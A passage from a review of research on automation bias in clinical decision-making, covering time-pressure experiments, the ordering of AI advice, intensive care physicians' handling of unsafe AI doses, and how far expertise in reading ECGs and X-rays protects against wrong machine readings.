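| Advice first | 41% and 59% | 77% and 74% | 76 and 41 |
| Own answer first | 36% and 44% | 79% and 76% | 79 and 55 |

When advice came first, the timers raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that time pressure makes people follow bad advice shown at the start. The first experiment found only a small rise, from 51% to 56%, which could be chance (p = 0.13). But its 159 participants alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and those who had worked with timers kept working fast after the timers disappeared, which would have hidden some of the effect.

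Even so, hurried participants did far better with the AI than without it. The timers cut accuracy by 15 points among people working alone but by only 3 among those with advice. The AI may also not have caused all of the rise in over-reliance, because hurried people make more mistakes of their own, and some of these will match the AI's, especially when both choose the same inferior medicine.

### Whether hurry fixes whatever came first

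These experiments suggest that people in a hurry stay with the first answer they have, whether it is the AI's or their own. Mastrianni and colleagues interpret the work of Rastogi and Cao this way. This pattern would also explain the trauma results, since participants who had answered early mostly kept their answers whatever the AI recommended. If so, time pressure should make people follow bad advice more when the advice comes first, and less when they make their own judgement first.

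The first prediction fits the evidence fairly well. It matches Rastogi's first experiment and Swaroop's second. It also matches Rosbach and colleagues' finding that pathologists, with the AI's figure already on the screen, relied on it slightly more under a countdown. The exception is the group in Rastogi's second experiment whose members agreed with the AI less when they had less time.

The second prediction fits Cao's result but not Swaroop's. Among participants who answered first, over-reliance rose with the timers instead of falling, from 37% to 42% in the first experiment and from 36% to 44% in the second. Each rise could be due to chance, and the data are also compatible with a slight fall, but neither experiment shows any sign of the protection that the rule predicts.

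The two results may differ because the time pressure came at different stages. Cao and colleagues could shorten the time for reconsidering without shortening the time for the first answer, whereas Swaroop's timers covered both. People who have to rush their first answer may be less attached to it and more willing to accept the AI's. If so, time pressure gives people less time to change their minds but also less reason to defend their first answer. Which effect is larger would depend on the task, as Cao and colleagues found when they varied the time for the first answer.

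It is also uncertain whether time pressure makes the order of advice matter more. With timers, over-reliance was higher when people saw the advice first than when they gave their own answer first (59% against 44%, p = 0.04). Without timers, the difference was small and not significant. But the increases in over-reliance under time pressure, 18 points in the advice-first group and 8 in the answer-first group, differ by only about 1.2 standard errors. The experiment supports showing advice second to people in a hurry, but it does not establish that doing so helps them more than it helps people with no time limit.

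### The cost of deciding before seeing advice

Requiring people to make a judgement before they see advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system to make people think for themselves. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. Mastrianni and colleagues report that the late recommendations in the trauma study often had a similar effect. But participants in that study didn't have to answer first, so those with no opinion could wait for the AI's.

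Answering before seeing the advice takes longer. Under the timers in Swaroop's second experiment, participants who answered first needed 55 seconds per puzzle, compared with 41 for those who saw the advice at once. Over 100 puzzles, this adds about 23 minutes. Inferior or wrong recommendations made up 40 of every 100, so the drop in over-reliance from 59% to 44% means about 6 fewer answers that matched them, or nearly four extra minutes for each one avoided. Four minutes is a short time to spend preventing a wrong decision about brain surgery but a long time for a routine blood test. Overall accuracy was only two points higher when participants answered first.

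Without timers, answering before seeing the advice took only three seconds longer than seeing the advice first. The difference grew under time pressure because people who saw the advice first sped up much more. They apparently used it as a shortcut, which is also the main attraction of such a tool in a crowded department. A rule that removes this shortcut by making clinicians answer first will slow them most on the busiest shifts, when they have the most reason to evade it.

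*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* points the same way for a different kind of work.

This 2026 experiment asked lay people to write an argumentative essay from a set of documents, with a chatbot available from the start, only at the end or not at all. Claire Fu, writing for the University of Chicago, explains that the task usually took about 20 minutes and that participants had either 10 or 30. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, the pattern tended to reverse. Fu presents the reversal as a firm finding, but the paper calls it only "a trend". Writing an essay differs from catching an error, but the result suggests that making people start alone does the most harm when time is short.

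Another drawback is that people may ignore good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues note that requiring a provisional decision can make people accept fewer recommendations, whether right or wrong. In their own experiment, participants who already held a wrong answer kept it in 51 of the 66 decisions where a correct recommendation contradicted it.

Some people may benefit from the delay more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided their participants into those who over-relied more and those who over-relied less. Among hurried participants who received the two kinds of advice in a random mix, those who over-relied more solved 55% of hard puzzles when advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. Answering first made the others slower and no more accurate on hard puzzles. This analysis was exploratory, but over-reliance was fairly stable, and a person's behaviour in the first half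 of the session predicted their behaviour in the second. A system could in principle delay its advice only on hard cases and only for people who tend to follow it too readily, but identifying those people would require a way to tell when the system's advice was wrong.

A less demanding option is to ask every clinician for an answer first and show the AI's advice only when it differs. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, compared this design with others. Clinicians would still have to record an answer each time, but they wouldn't have to read advice they already agree with. The design would not catch mistakes that the clinician and the AI share, like the 26 in the trauma study.

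Clinicians may also object to the extra steps, which is why ophthalmologists cited by Mastrianni and colleagues disliked measures against bias. Participants in the trauma study also worried about the legal consequences of ignoring a recommendation. If a system stored each clinician's first answer beside the AI's, a lawyer could easily find every disagreement, and that might push clinicians towards the AI's answer when they revise.

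In a trauma room it is also hard to choose when to ask the clinician for her own judgement. Information arrives throughout, and the AI often receives it no sooner than the team does. An early recommendation can still influence whether the team prepares blood, but it rests on less information and is more likely to be wrong. The clinician's early answer has the same weakness, and a system that demands it after the ambulance report may commit her to a guess. She would give a better-informed answer after the examination, but by then a bleeding child may already need the transfusion.

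## Intensive care physicians given unsafe doses without time pressure

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 intensive care physicians who, unlike the clinicians in the trauma study, were not under time pressure. They rejected most of the unsafe drug doses that an AI suggested, but also more than a quarter of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, which probably made them easy to spot. A larger experiment in 2026 used a real AI with less obvious errors, and the physicians followed some of its poor advice, but not all of it.

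### Six patients in a simulated ward

The physicians worked in a simulation suite at Imperial College London, where each assessed six patients with sepsis. The patient was a mannequin, a researcher played the nurse, and the room had a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. After examining the patient, the physician chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then showed the AI's doses and four explanations for them. The physician could revise the doses and ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, she said whether she would stop the AI's doses if they were about to be given automatically.

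Festor and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves and presented them as coming from a fictitious AI. Each physician received six, four safe and two unsafe. The unsafe ones were large overdoses or underdoses, such as a steep increase in noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, so that physicians would start with some trust in the system. They were told that the AI had performed well on past records but had not been tested on new patients, which may have made them more cautious than they would be with an established tool.

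Festor and colleagues state that there was no time pressure. They allotted 45 minutes for the six patients because trial runs had taken about seven minutes per patient, and physicians worked at their own pace. The 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data averaged 5.4 minutes per patient.

| Response to the AI's doses | Unsafe (76 cases) | Safe (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop them | 83% | 29% |
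| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Would stop them or asked for an opinion | 92% | Not reported |

The abstract compares a 92% rejection rate for unsafe recommendations with a 29% rate for safe ones, but only the 92% includes requests for help. If the rate for safe recommendations also included them, it would be between 36% and 65%, depending on how often a physician both rejected a recommendation and asked for help with it.

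Physicians would have stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. They asked for help with another 7 and let the other 6 through. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the 7, which is plausible. But physicians had already wanted help with 40% of patients before they saw any advice, so some of these requests may have had nothing to do with the AI. Asking for help also works only if a senior colleague is free, and a crowded emergency department may not have one.

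### Why the 29% matters

The 83% alone could reflect a general readiness to reject advice, so the calculation of sensitivity also needs the 29%:

d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.29) = 0.95 − (−0.55) ≈ 1.5

If the 228 cases are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the physicians' sensitivity runs from about 1.1 to 1.9. The physicians could clearly tell unsafe doses from safe ones, but they also rejected advice quite readily. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had a sensitivity of about 1 and rejected only 8% of correct alerts. If the physicians had been as reluctant to reject safe advice as those students, they would have caught about 54% of the unsafe doses at a sensitivity of 1.5, instead of 83%. Much of the apparent gap between the two groups may therefore come from how willing they were to reject advice.

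If hurry made physicians less willing to stop advice but left their sensitivity at 1.5, they would catch fewer of the unsafe doses:

| Safe doses stopped | Unsafe doses caught |
|---|---|
| 29% (observed) | 83% (observed) |
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 5% | 45% |

Physicians in a real department would have good reason to stop fewer recommendations. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, and so were most of those that physicians stopped. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones, or more than six safe recommendations for each unsafe one. Each refusal would also take time, because someone would have to work out another dose, whereas physicians in the simulation only had to answer the researcher's question.

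Some refusals of safe doses, however, may not have been mistakes. Nobody knows the best dose of fluid or noradrenaline for an individual patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, so the labels were reasonable but open to dispute. A physician may also refuse a safe dose because she prefers a different one. The calculated sensitivity would then understate how well she recognised danger.

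### How the physicians caught the errors

Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data on where half of the physicians looked. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports their fixations, the moments when the eye holds still on one place. Physicians made an average of 704 fixations on the AI's screen when its advice was safe and 962 when it was unsafe, an increase of 37%. They did not look at the chart, monitor or patient significantly more after unsafe advice.

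The physicians rejected doses without going back to the patient's data, but they had examined the patient and chosen their own doses only a moment earlier. They could therefore check the AI's numbers against independent information by comparing them with their own doses from memory, though a camera would not record this as a check. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory of expert decisions that fits this account. In this theory, experts recognise a pattern in a case and then consider possible plans one at a time, without weighing every option from the start.

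The size of the errors supports this explanation. Physicians' final noradrenaline doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. A physician's first choice typically differed from the group's average by 0.04. The unsafe doses were therefore several times further from the doses physicians wanted than those doses usually were from each other, so a physician who had just chosen a dose could quickly see that the AI's was strange.

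If the physicians caught the errors this way, time pressure would do the most harm before the AI's advice appeared. A physician who has had one minute with the patient instead of four or five has a less reliable dose of her own to compare with the AI's, and one who reads the recommendation first may have none. The final comparison also took time. Fixations on the AI screen lasted at least about an eighth of a second on average, so the 258 extra ones took half a minute or more. The physicians may have spent some of that time answering the researcher's questions, but a physician with a full waiting room might not look for that long.

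The eye-tracking data cannot establish whether looking longer helped physicians detect the errors, because physicians may have looked longer after noticing something wrong. People blink less when they concentrate, but these physicians blinked about twice as often while looking at the AI's screen and its explanations as while looking at the chart, monitor and patient. The number of fixations may therefore overstate how hard they were thinking about the advice.

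Physicians were sometimes influenced by doses they rejected. Noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from the physicians' first choices, so if the shifts were towards the AI's dose, physicians moved about a fifth of the way in both cases. This estimate is rough because it combines data from all 38 physicians with data from the 19 who had eye-tracking, but it agrees with Festor and colleagues' finding that the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician could therefore reject the AI's dose and still prescribe a worse dose than she had first chosen. Festor and colleagues describe such an influence in detail in only one case, where it seemed to disappear among physicians who had not asked for help.

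### Whether explanations help

Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard against wrong advice. The idea is that a physician who sees why the AI chose a dose will notice a flaw in the reasoning and reject it. The four explanations in the simulation gave:

- how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the risk of death
- the five facts about the patient that had influenced the AI most
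- the three most influential earlier patients in its training data

The explanations received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. This difference was not statistically significant, and Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few physicians to detect one. They say the extra attention to the AI's screen went almost entirely to the recommendation itself. But if the averages are for each of four explanations, as they appear to be, the explanations together account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. The experiment gives no clear evidence that physicians used the explanations to catch errors, but it does not show that they ignored them.

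Reading the explanations more closely could not reliably expose an unsafe dose, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the AI's dose was safe or unsafe. No group worked without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether they raised or lowered the number of unsafe doses physicians stopped. Physicians rated the explanations as useful overall (3.2 out of 4), but those who rated a particular type highly did not look at it more.

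Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-clinicians followed advice more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or bad. The participants may have taken the explanation itself as a sign that the advice was sound. In another experiment, explanations did not prevent clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations for antidepressants. Sivaraman and colleagues describe the wider evidence on explanations, confidence estimates and similar aids as inconsistent across studies.

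Explanations also take time to read, so a hurried physician may ignore them or notice only that one exists. Noticing an explanation without reading it is the response most likely to increase automation bias, but none of these experiments tested this under time pressure.

### Seniority and small numbers

The experiment gives a reasonable average across the 38 physicians, but each saw only two unsafe recommendations, which is too few to identify those who were reliably good at catching errors.

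Festor and colleagues report that junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations, senior physicians 83%, and all physicians together 83%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because 45% of the physicians were junior and the total should fall between the two groups. The senior figure may have been about 86%. Whether it was 83% or 86%, the gap is small enough to be chance, so the experiment does not show that seniority protected physicians against unsafe doses. Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often (70% against 28%). Counting those requests, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%.

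Senior physicians were underrepresented in the eye-tracking data, making up 55% of all participants but only 32% of those with usable data. If they check advice differently, for example by looking back at the chart less, the averages would mostly not show it.

Festor and colleagues did test social pressure. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to talk the physician out of stopping it. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, agreed to allow an unsafe dose they had planned to stop. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but they suggest that a colleague can sometimes persuade a physician to accept an AI error the physician has already caught.

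The most important limitation is that the unsafe doses were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe may have raised the share of unsafe doses that physicians stopped. A tenfold dosing error is easier to notice than a dose slightly too high for a patient with a weak heart, and a real AI may make smaller errors more often.

### Less obvious errors from a real AI

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) tested less obvious errors in a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. The participants were 228 American critical care physicians. Of these, 210 had at least five years' experience in intensive care, and 14 had trained first in emergency medicine.

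The AI finds 100 past patients similar to the current one and estimates the risk of death under each of 12 treatment plans. On the records of 6,928 patients, its choices seemed better overall than the original doctors' choices, but not in several kinds of complex case. Sivaraman and colleagues chose six complex cases for the experiment. One was an 87-year-old woman with pneumonia and falling blood pressure who might have needed a ventilator if given more fluid.

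Each physician read four to six of these cases online and chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs. Five experts had rated every combination without seeing the AI's advice, and the highest-rated combinations for each case counted as optimal. Each physician received one randomly assigned type of AI advice in all but one case, and that case served as the comparison without AI.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
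|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did 24.5 points better than they would have done by always following it. Physicians without AI were already 15.3 points better than the recommendations, so seeing the advice might have added the remaining 9.2 points, but that improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). It was weaker still in the preregistered analysis, which used the experts' full seven-point ratings. In that analysis, the odds of a better rating were 1.22 times as high with a recommendation as without AI, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.67.

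The physicians also followed some poor advice. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they had not seen the recommendation. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. When the AI listed poor options to consider, the share of physicians who chose one of them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. The share who chose a good treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1% when the AI wrongly listed it among the options to avoid.

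Sivaraman and colleagues argue that physicians given a single recommendation often improved poor advice instead of accepting or ignoring it. In cases with poor recommendations, seeing the advice raised the share who chose a neighbouring treatment, one step from the recommended one on the grid of fluids and drugs, from 25.5% to 38.8% (p = 0.09). Neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. In cases with good recommendations, the share who chose a neighbouring treatment fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. They conclude that physicians adjusted the advice according to its quality.

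The same pattern could arise if every physician simply moved one step towards whatever the AI recommended. When the advice was good, almost half of them would have started one step away, so they would move from the neighbouring group onto the recommendation itself. When the advice was poor, most would have started further away, so many would move into the neighbouring group. If the best treatment happened to be in that group, they would improve without having noticed that the advice was poor. Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data. Physicians gave only one answer per case, so nobody knows where an individual started, and the experiment could not count negative consultations.

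Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely than the others to say that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. Several of those who saw a list of options found it confusing or frustrating. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that lists took more mental effort to interpret, but they did not measure cognitive load. If they are right, advice that leaves the choice more open could suit a busy physician less well than a single answer that she can quickly compare with her own.

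The paper describes no time limit. Physicians took a median of 106 seconds to decide a case, and half took between 73 and 159 seconds. The median is well under the 5.4 minutes per patient in the simulated ward, but these physicians were reading a page of text and had no patient to examine.

### Comparison with hurried clinicians

Unhurried physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, but time may not explain why rates in other experiments were much lower. The trauma clinicians, for example, gave the right answer in only about half of the decisions where they saw wrong advice. However, that advice concerned borderline cases, while the unsafe doses in the simulated ward were extreme. The prescribing students had no deadline and still followed most false warnings, so having time is not enough to prevent such errors.

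The two sepsis experiments also differ from each other, although neither set a countdown. One tested whether physicians would stop a dangerous dose, and the other tested whether they would find the best treatment. Physicians in the simulated ward had to choose a dose before they saw the AI's, while those in the 2026 experiment did not have to answer first. Any of these differences could affect the results more than a few extra minutes would.

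Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation could not reproduce the competing priorities and time pressure of a real intensive care unit. Researchers could test these effects directly by giving similar physicians the same unsafe doses with and without a deadline, or with one patient and with several. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 83% to 70% in the share of unsafe doses stopped, they would need about 160 unsafe recommendations in each condition, roughly twice the 76 that Festor and colleagues had in total.

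## ECGs and X-rays: how far expertise protects

Experienced readers reject a machine's wrong readings more often than beginners do, but they still accept many of them. The evidence comes from studies of computer ECG readings, the oldest automated advice in emergency care, and from experiments with mammograms and chest X-rays. These studies compared readers with different training but did not vary time pressure, so they can't show whether hurry or cognitive load makes experts follow wrong advice.

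### The reading printed on an ECG

Almost every modern ECG machine prints a suggested diagnosis with the tracing. The software measures features such as the heart rate and the intervals between waves, and labels the abnormalities it finds. According to Emergency Medicine Cases' *ECG computer interpretation errors*, the software cannot compare the tracing with the patient's older ones or take the patient into account. EMOttawa's *Computer Based ECG Interpretation* (2021), a teaching article for emergency physicians, adds that the software has trouble detecting pacemakers.

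ECG software also misses heart attacks. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a test on 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital. Half showed a STEMI, a heart attack that usually requires doctors to reopen a blocked artery immediately. The software identified 58 of these 100 and raised no false alarms on the other 100. When it missed one, it most often printed that the data were too poor to interpret or that the ECG was "abnormal" but "unconfirmed". These messages are unhelpful, but they are less likely to reassure a physician than the word "normal".

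Guidelines recommend that a physician read the ECG of any patient with chest pain within 10 minutes of arrival. According to *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency physicians therefore interrupt other work several times a shift to read an ECG, often from a patient they have not met. *Ischemic ECG Pattern Recognition to Facilitate Interpretation While Task Switching* describes a course that trains residents to decide in under ten seconds, in the middle of another task, whether an ECG calls for emergency treatment of a blocked artery.

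Some departments have a second chance to catch a mistake. *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG* describes a department where staff recorded ECGs for chest pain, fainting, weakness and several other complaints. They took each ECG straight to a senior emergency physician, then put it in the chart for the treating physician. The treating physician has more information, but she may look less carefully if she knows that a colleague has already screened the tracing.

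Most clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* did not trust the printed ECG reading, and some had learned in training to ignore it. Ignoring it prevents commission errors but means losing any help it offers. The reading is also hard to ignore. Interviewees said that a printed diagnosis they could not see in the tracing made them uneasy, and one recalled being unable to find the heart attack on an ECG headed "STEMI".

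### Wrong readings in patients' records

*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) used medical records to measure how often doctors correct the software in ordinary work. It examined 2,298 ECGs that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. The computer was wrong on 442 of them (19%), from 382 patients. The physician who ordered the ECG failed to correct the mistake in 92 of these patients (24%). Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots, and 90 had unnecessary tests.

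In Swedish primary care, doctors left a larger share of errors uncorrected. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* found false readings of atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm, in 89 of 988 patients. Doctors did not correct 36 of the 89 (40%), and 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots). Expertise may explain the difference between 24% and 40%, but the studies also differed in their patients, software and methods. The Swedish study relied on medical records to judge whether a doctor had corrected a reading.

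Both reviews started from diagnoses that the computer had made, so they could count commission errors but not cases in which both the computer and the doctor missed atrial fibrillation. They also do not show how busy the doctors were when they read the ECGs.

### Experiments with wrong ECG diagnoses

In an early experiment that Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti published in 2003, wrong computer readings significantly influenced 30 residents who interpreted 23 ECGs. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, reports a much larger test with 30 junior doctors at a Czech hospital. Fifteen were training in cardiology and 15 in other branches of internal medicine, such as blood diseases or cancer. All regularly worked in the hospital's emergency department.

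Each doctor read the same 100 ECGs three times, at intervals of four weeks. In the first round, the ECGs had no suggested diagnosis. In the second, each had one suggestion, deliberately wrong for half of the ECGs, and the doctor either confirmed it or wrote a different diagnosis. Half of the doctors did these two rounds in reverse order. In the last round, each ECG had four suggestions, one of which was correct. The doctors had no information about the patients and no time limit.

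| Response to a single suggestion | Cardiology trainees | Other trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct diagnosis | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The cardiology trainees seem to have been better at telling wrong diagnoses from right ones, rather than simply more sceptical, because the two groups accepted correct diagnoses about equally often. But with only 15 doctors in each group, the difference in how often they accepted wrong diagnoses could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The cardiology trainees had also trained slightly longer, an average of 36 months compared with 28.

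Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analysed what appear to be the same 9,000 readings. They report that accuracy "dropped by" 43% among cardiology trainees and 59% among the others when the suggested diagnosis was wrong. These figures probably compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, which would make them a poor measure of the harm from wrong suggestions. In the earlier analysis, the odds of a correct reading were only 1.40 times as high with no suggestion as with a wrong one. If doctors were right 55% of the time on their own, a wrong suggestion would lower that to about 47%. Most of the reported drop in each group would then come from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

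Wrong suggestions also affected doctors who rejected them. When cardiology trainees read an ECG correctly, they rated their confidence at 8.4 out of 10 if the suggestion was right and 7.8 if it was wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was weak throughout, and Bond and colleagues found that it was weaker still when the suggestion was wrong. Cardiology trainees were also more confident than the others when their readings were dangerously wrong. A doctor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she needs to check.

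Doctors read more accurately with four suggestions than with none. Novotny and colleagues recommend this format because it makes people compare diagnoses, whereas a single suggestion encourages anchoring. But one of the four was always correct, which real software cannot guarantee, and the round with four suggestions always came last. Four suggestions also take longer to read than one, which matters to a physician trained to decide in ten seconds.

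All these results concern what doctors thought the ECG showed. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, also asked doctors what they would do. They gave 105 internal and emergency medicine residents a short case and a single ECG. Some copies of the ECG had an incorrect computer reading of acute ischaemia (too little blood reaching part of the heart muscle), and the others had no computer reading.

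The computer's wrong reading did not significantly change how residents interpreted the ECG. But 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery, compared with 10% of those who did not. The gap remained among residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia, at 54% compared with 25%. The computer's agreement may have made these residents confident enough to recommend the procedure. The pathologists faced a similar problem when the AI repeated their own mistakes. The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that experiments which record only diagnoses can miss some of the harm.

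### Mammograms and chest X-rays

Research on images includes readers with far more experience. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms (breast X-rays used to look for cancer). Each mammogram came with an AI's suggested rating of how suspicious it looked, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
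|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, since the very experienced radiologists overcame more than twice as many wrong suggestions, but they still misrated more than half of those mammograms. As with the ECGs, the gap between the columns reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, and the two columns cover different mammograms. The 45.5% therefore does not mean that the AI caused all the other mistakes.

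Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI was right, so a hospital could easily overlook the difference between them. If 12 of 40 AI suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones 71%. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologists responded the same way, the figures would be 77% and 80%. An audit of overall accuracy would need many cases to detect that smaller gap, even though the inexperienced group would still be much worse at catching the AI's errors.

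Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave radiologists and internal and emergency medicine physicians a mix of correct and wrong advice on chest X-rays. Wrong advice made both groups less accurate, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Expertise in reading images therefore did not fully protect the radiologists, and asking a colleague instead of an AI would not necessarily prevent such errors.

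A newer study is much closer to emergency practice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) surveyed 231 physicians working in Turkish emergency departments, including 53 emergency medicine specialists. Each looked at 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax, or air leaking into the space around a lung. They said whether they could see a pneumothorax, then looked at the AI's markings and said whether they would order a CT scan. Every AI output was correct, so the study could not test whether physicians resist wrong advice.

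The AI seemed to help physicians find pneumothoraces they had missed. In 339 responses to the subtle cases, physicians at first saw no pneumothorax, and in 211 of these (62%) they asked for a CT after seeing the AI's markings. Cırıl and colleagues also report that "capture" of subtle cases rose from 55% to 85%. But they counted a case as captured if the physician recognised it at first or wanted a CT afterwards, so this figure could not fall whatever the AI displayed.

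The survey questions add to the uncertainty, because the two answers contradicted each other in 30% of responses, for example when a physician who had seen a pneumothorax said the AI had made them drop the CT. Across all 20 X-rays, the share of responses in favour of a CT rose from 8% to 27%. When the contradictory responses are excluded, it rose only from 12% to 17%.

The AI gave no wrong outputs in this study, so none of the contradictions can reflect automation bias in which physicians abandon a correct judgement after a wrong output, although Cırıl and colleagues suggest that some could. They also argue that experience is not a sufficient safeguard, since specialists greatly increased their CT requests in subtle cases. But a specialist who follows a correct alert about something she missed is using the AI well. It is unknown how many of the same physicians would have followed a false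 alert.

Studies that plant many errors are also weak evidence about the overall value of AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. AI support can therefore help overall even if radiologists accept some of its errors. The trial did not randomly assign radiologists to heavier or lighter workloads, so it can't show whether tired readers catch fewer errors.

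### Years, specialty and skill

Expertise can mean years of practice, membership of a specialty or skill at the particular task. These tend to go together. A cardiologist with 20 years' experience has all three when she reads an ECG, but she may be no better than a resident at reading a chest X-ray.

Skill at the task has the most direct connection to catching errors, because it gives the reader her own answer to compare with the machine's. EMOttawa gives pooled figures for the accuracy of ECG readings without computer help: 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practising physicians and 75% for cardiologists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people accept a wrong diagnosis 10% of the time when they could have read the ECG correctly themselves and 80% of the time when they could not:

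share of wrong diagnoses accepted = 0.1 × skill + 0.8 × (1 − skill)

Students would then accept 51% of wrong diagnoses and cardiologists 28%, although both groups are equally trusting. Experts may therefore do better than beginners just because they know the answer more often, not because they are more sceptical or check more carefully. By the same reasoning, an expert loses most of her protection on a case she cannot read.

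Job titles and years of experience are both imprecise guides to this skill. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites accuracies from 4% to 95% across studies of doctors and students reading ECGs. In the pneumothorax study, physicians' accuracy without AI was 83% among recent graduates, 80% after one to three years, 92% after four to ten years and 91% after more than ten. Accuracy was 92% for specialists, 85% for general practitioners and 84% for residents.

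The best evidence that experience protects against wrong advice comes from the mammography experiment, in which the more experienced readers were probably also more skilled. The evidence that specialty protects is weaker, because the difference between cardiology trainees and others could be due to chance. Years of experience alone are a doubtful predictor of protection, since more experienced pathologists relied less on AI in general, and senior intensive care physicians stopped only slightly more unsafe doses than juniors.

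None of these comparisons grouped readers by individual skill. Novotny and colleagues could have done so, since every doctor read the same 100 ECGs without a suggestion, but they reported results by specialty. A comparison within each specialty would show whether the doctors who read best alone also rejected wrong diagnoses most often.

Experts tend to read ECGs by fast recognition, according to eye-tracking research cited by Novotny and colleagues, so they may keep much of the benefit of their skill when hurried. A beginner who works through the tracing step by step might not finish in ten seconds. Cırıl and colleagues write that reliance on automation grows with time pressure and cognitive load, but they take this from earlier literature and did not test it.

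Skill can also decline. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in which doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI use was the cause, regular use could gradually weaken the skill doctors need to catch the AI's mistakes.

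## Wrong diagnostic advice from language models

A diagnosis from a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, usually takes longer to check than a reading printed on an ECG, because the physician has to go back to the patient's history and to what she knows about the disease. In trials that tested wrong diagnostic advice from LLMs, physicians followed some of it, even after training in how to evaluate it. None of these trials varied time pressure, so they cannot show whether hurried physicians would have followed more.

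### Errors in three of six answers

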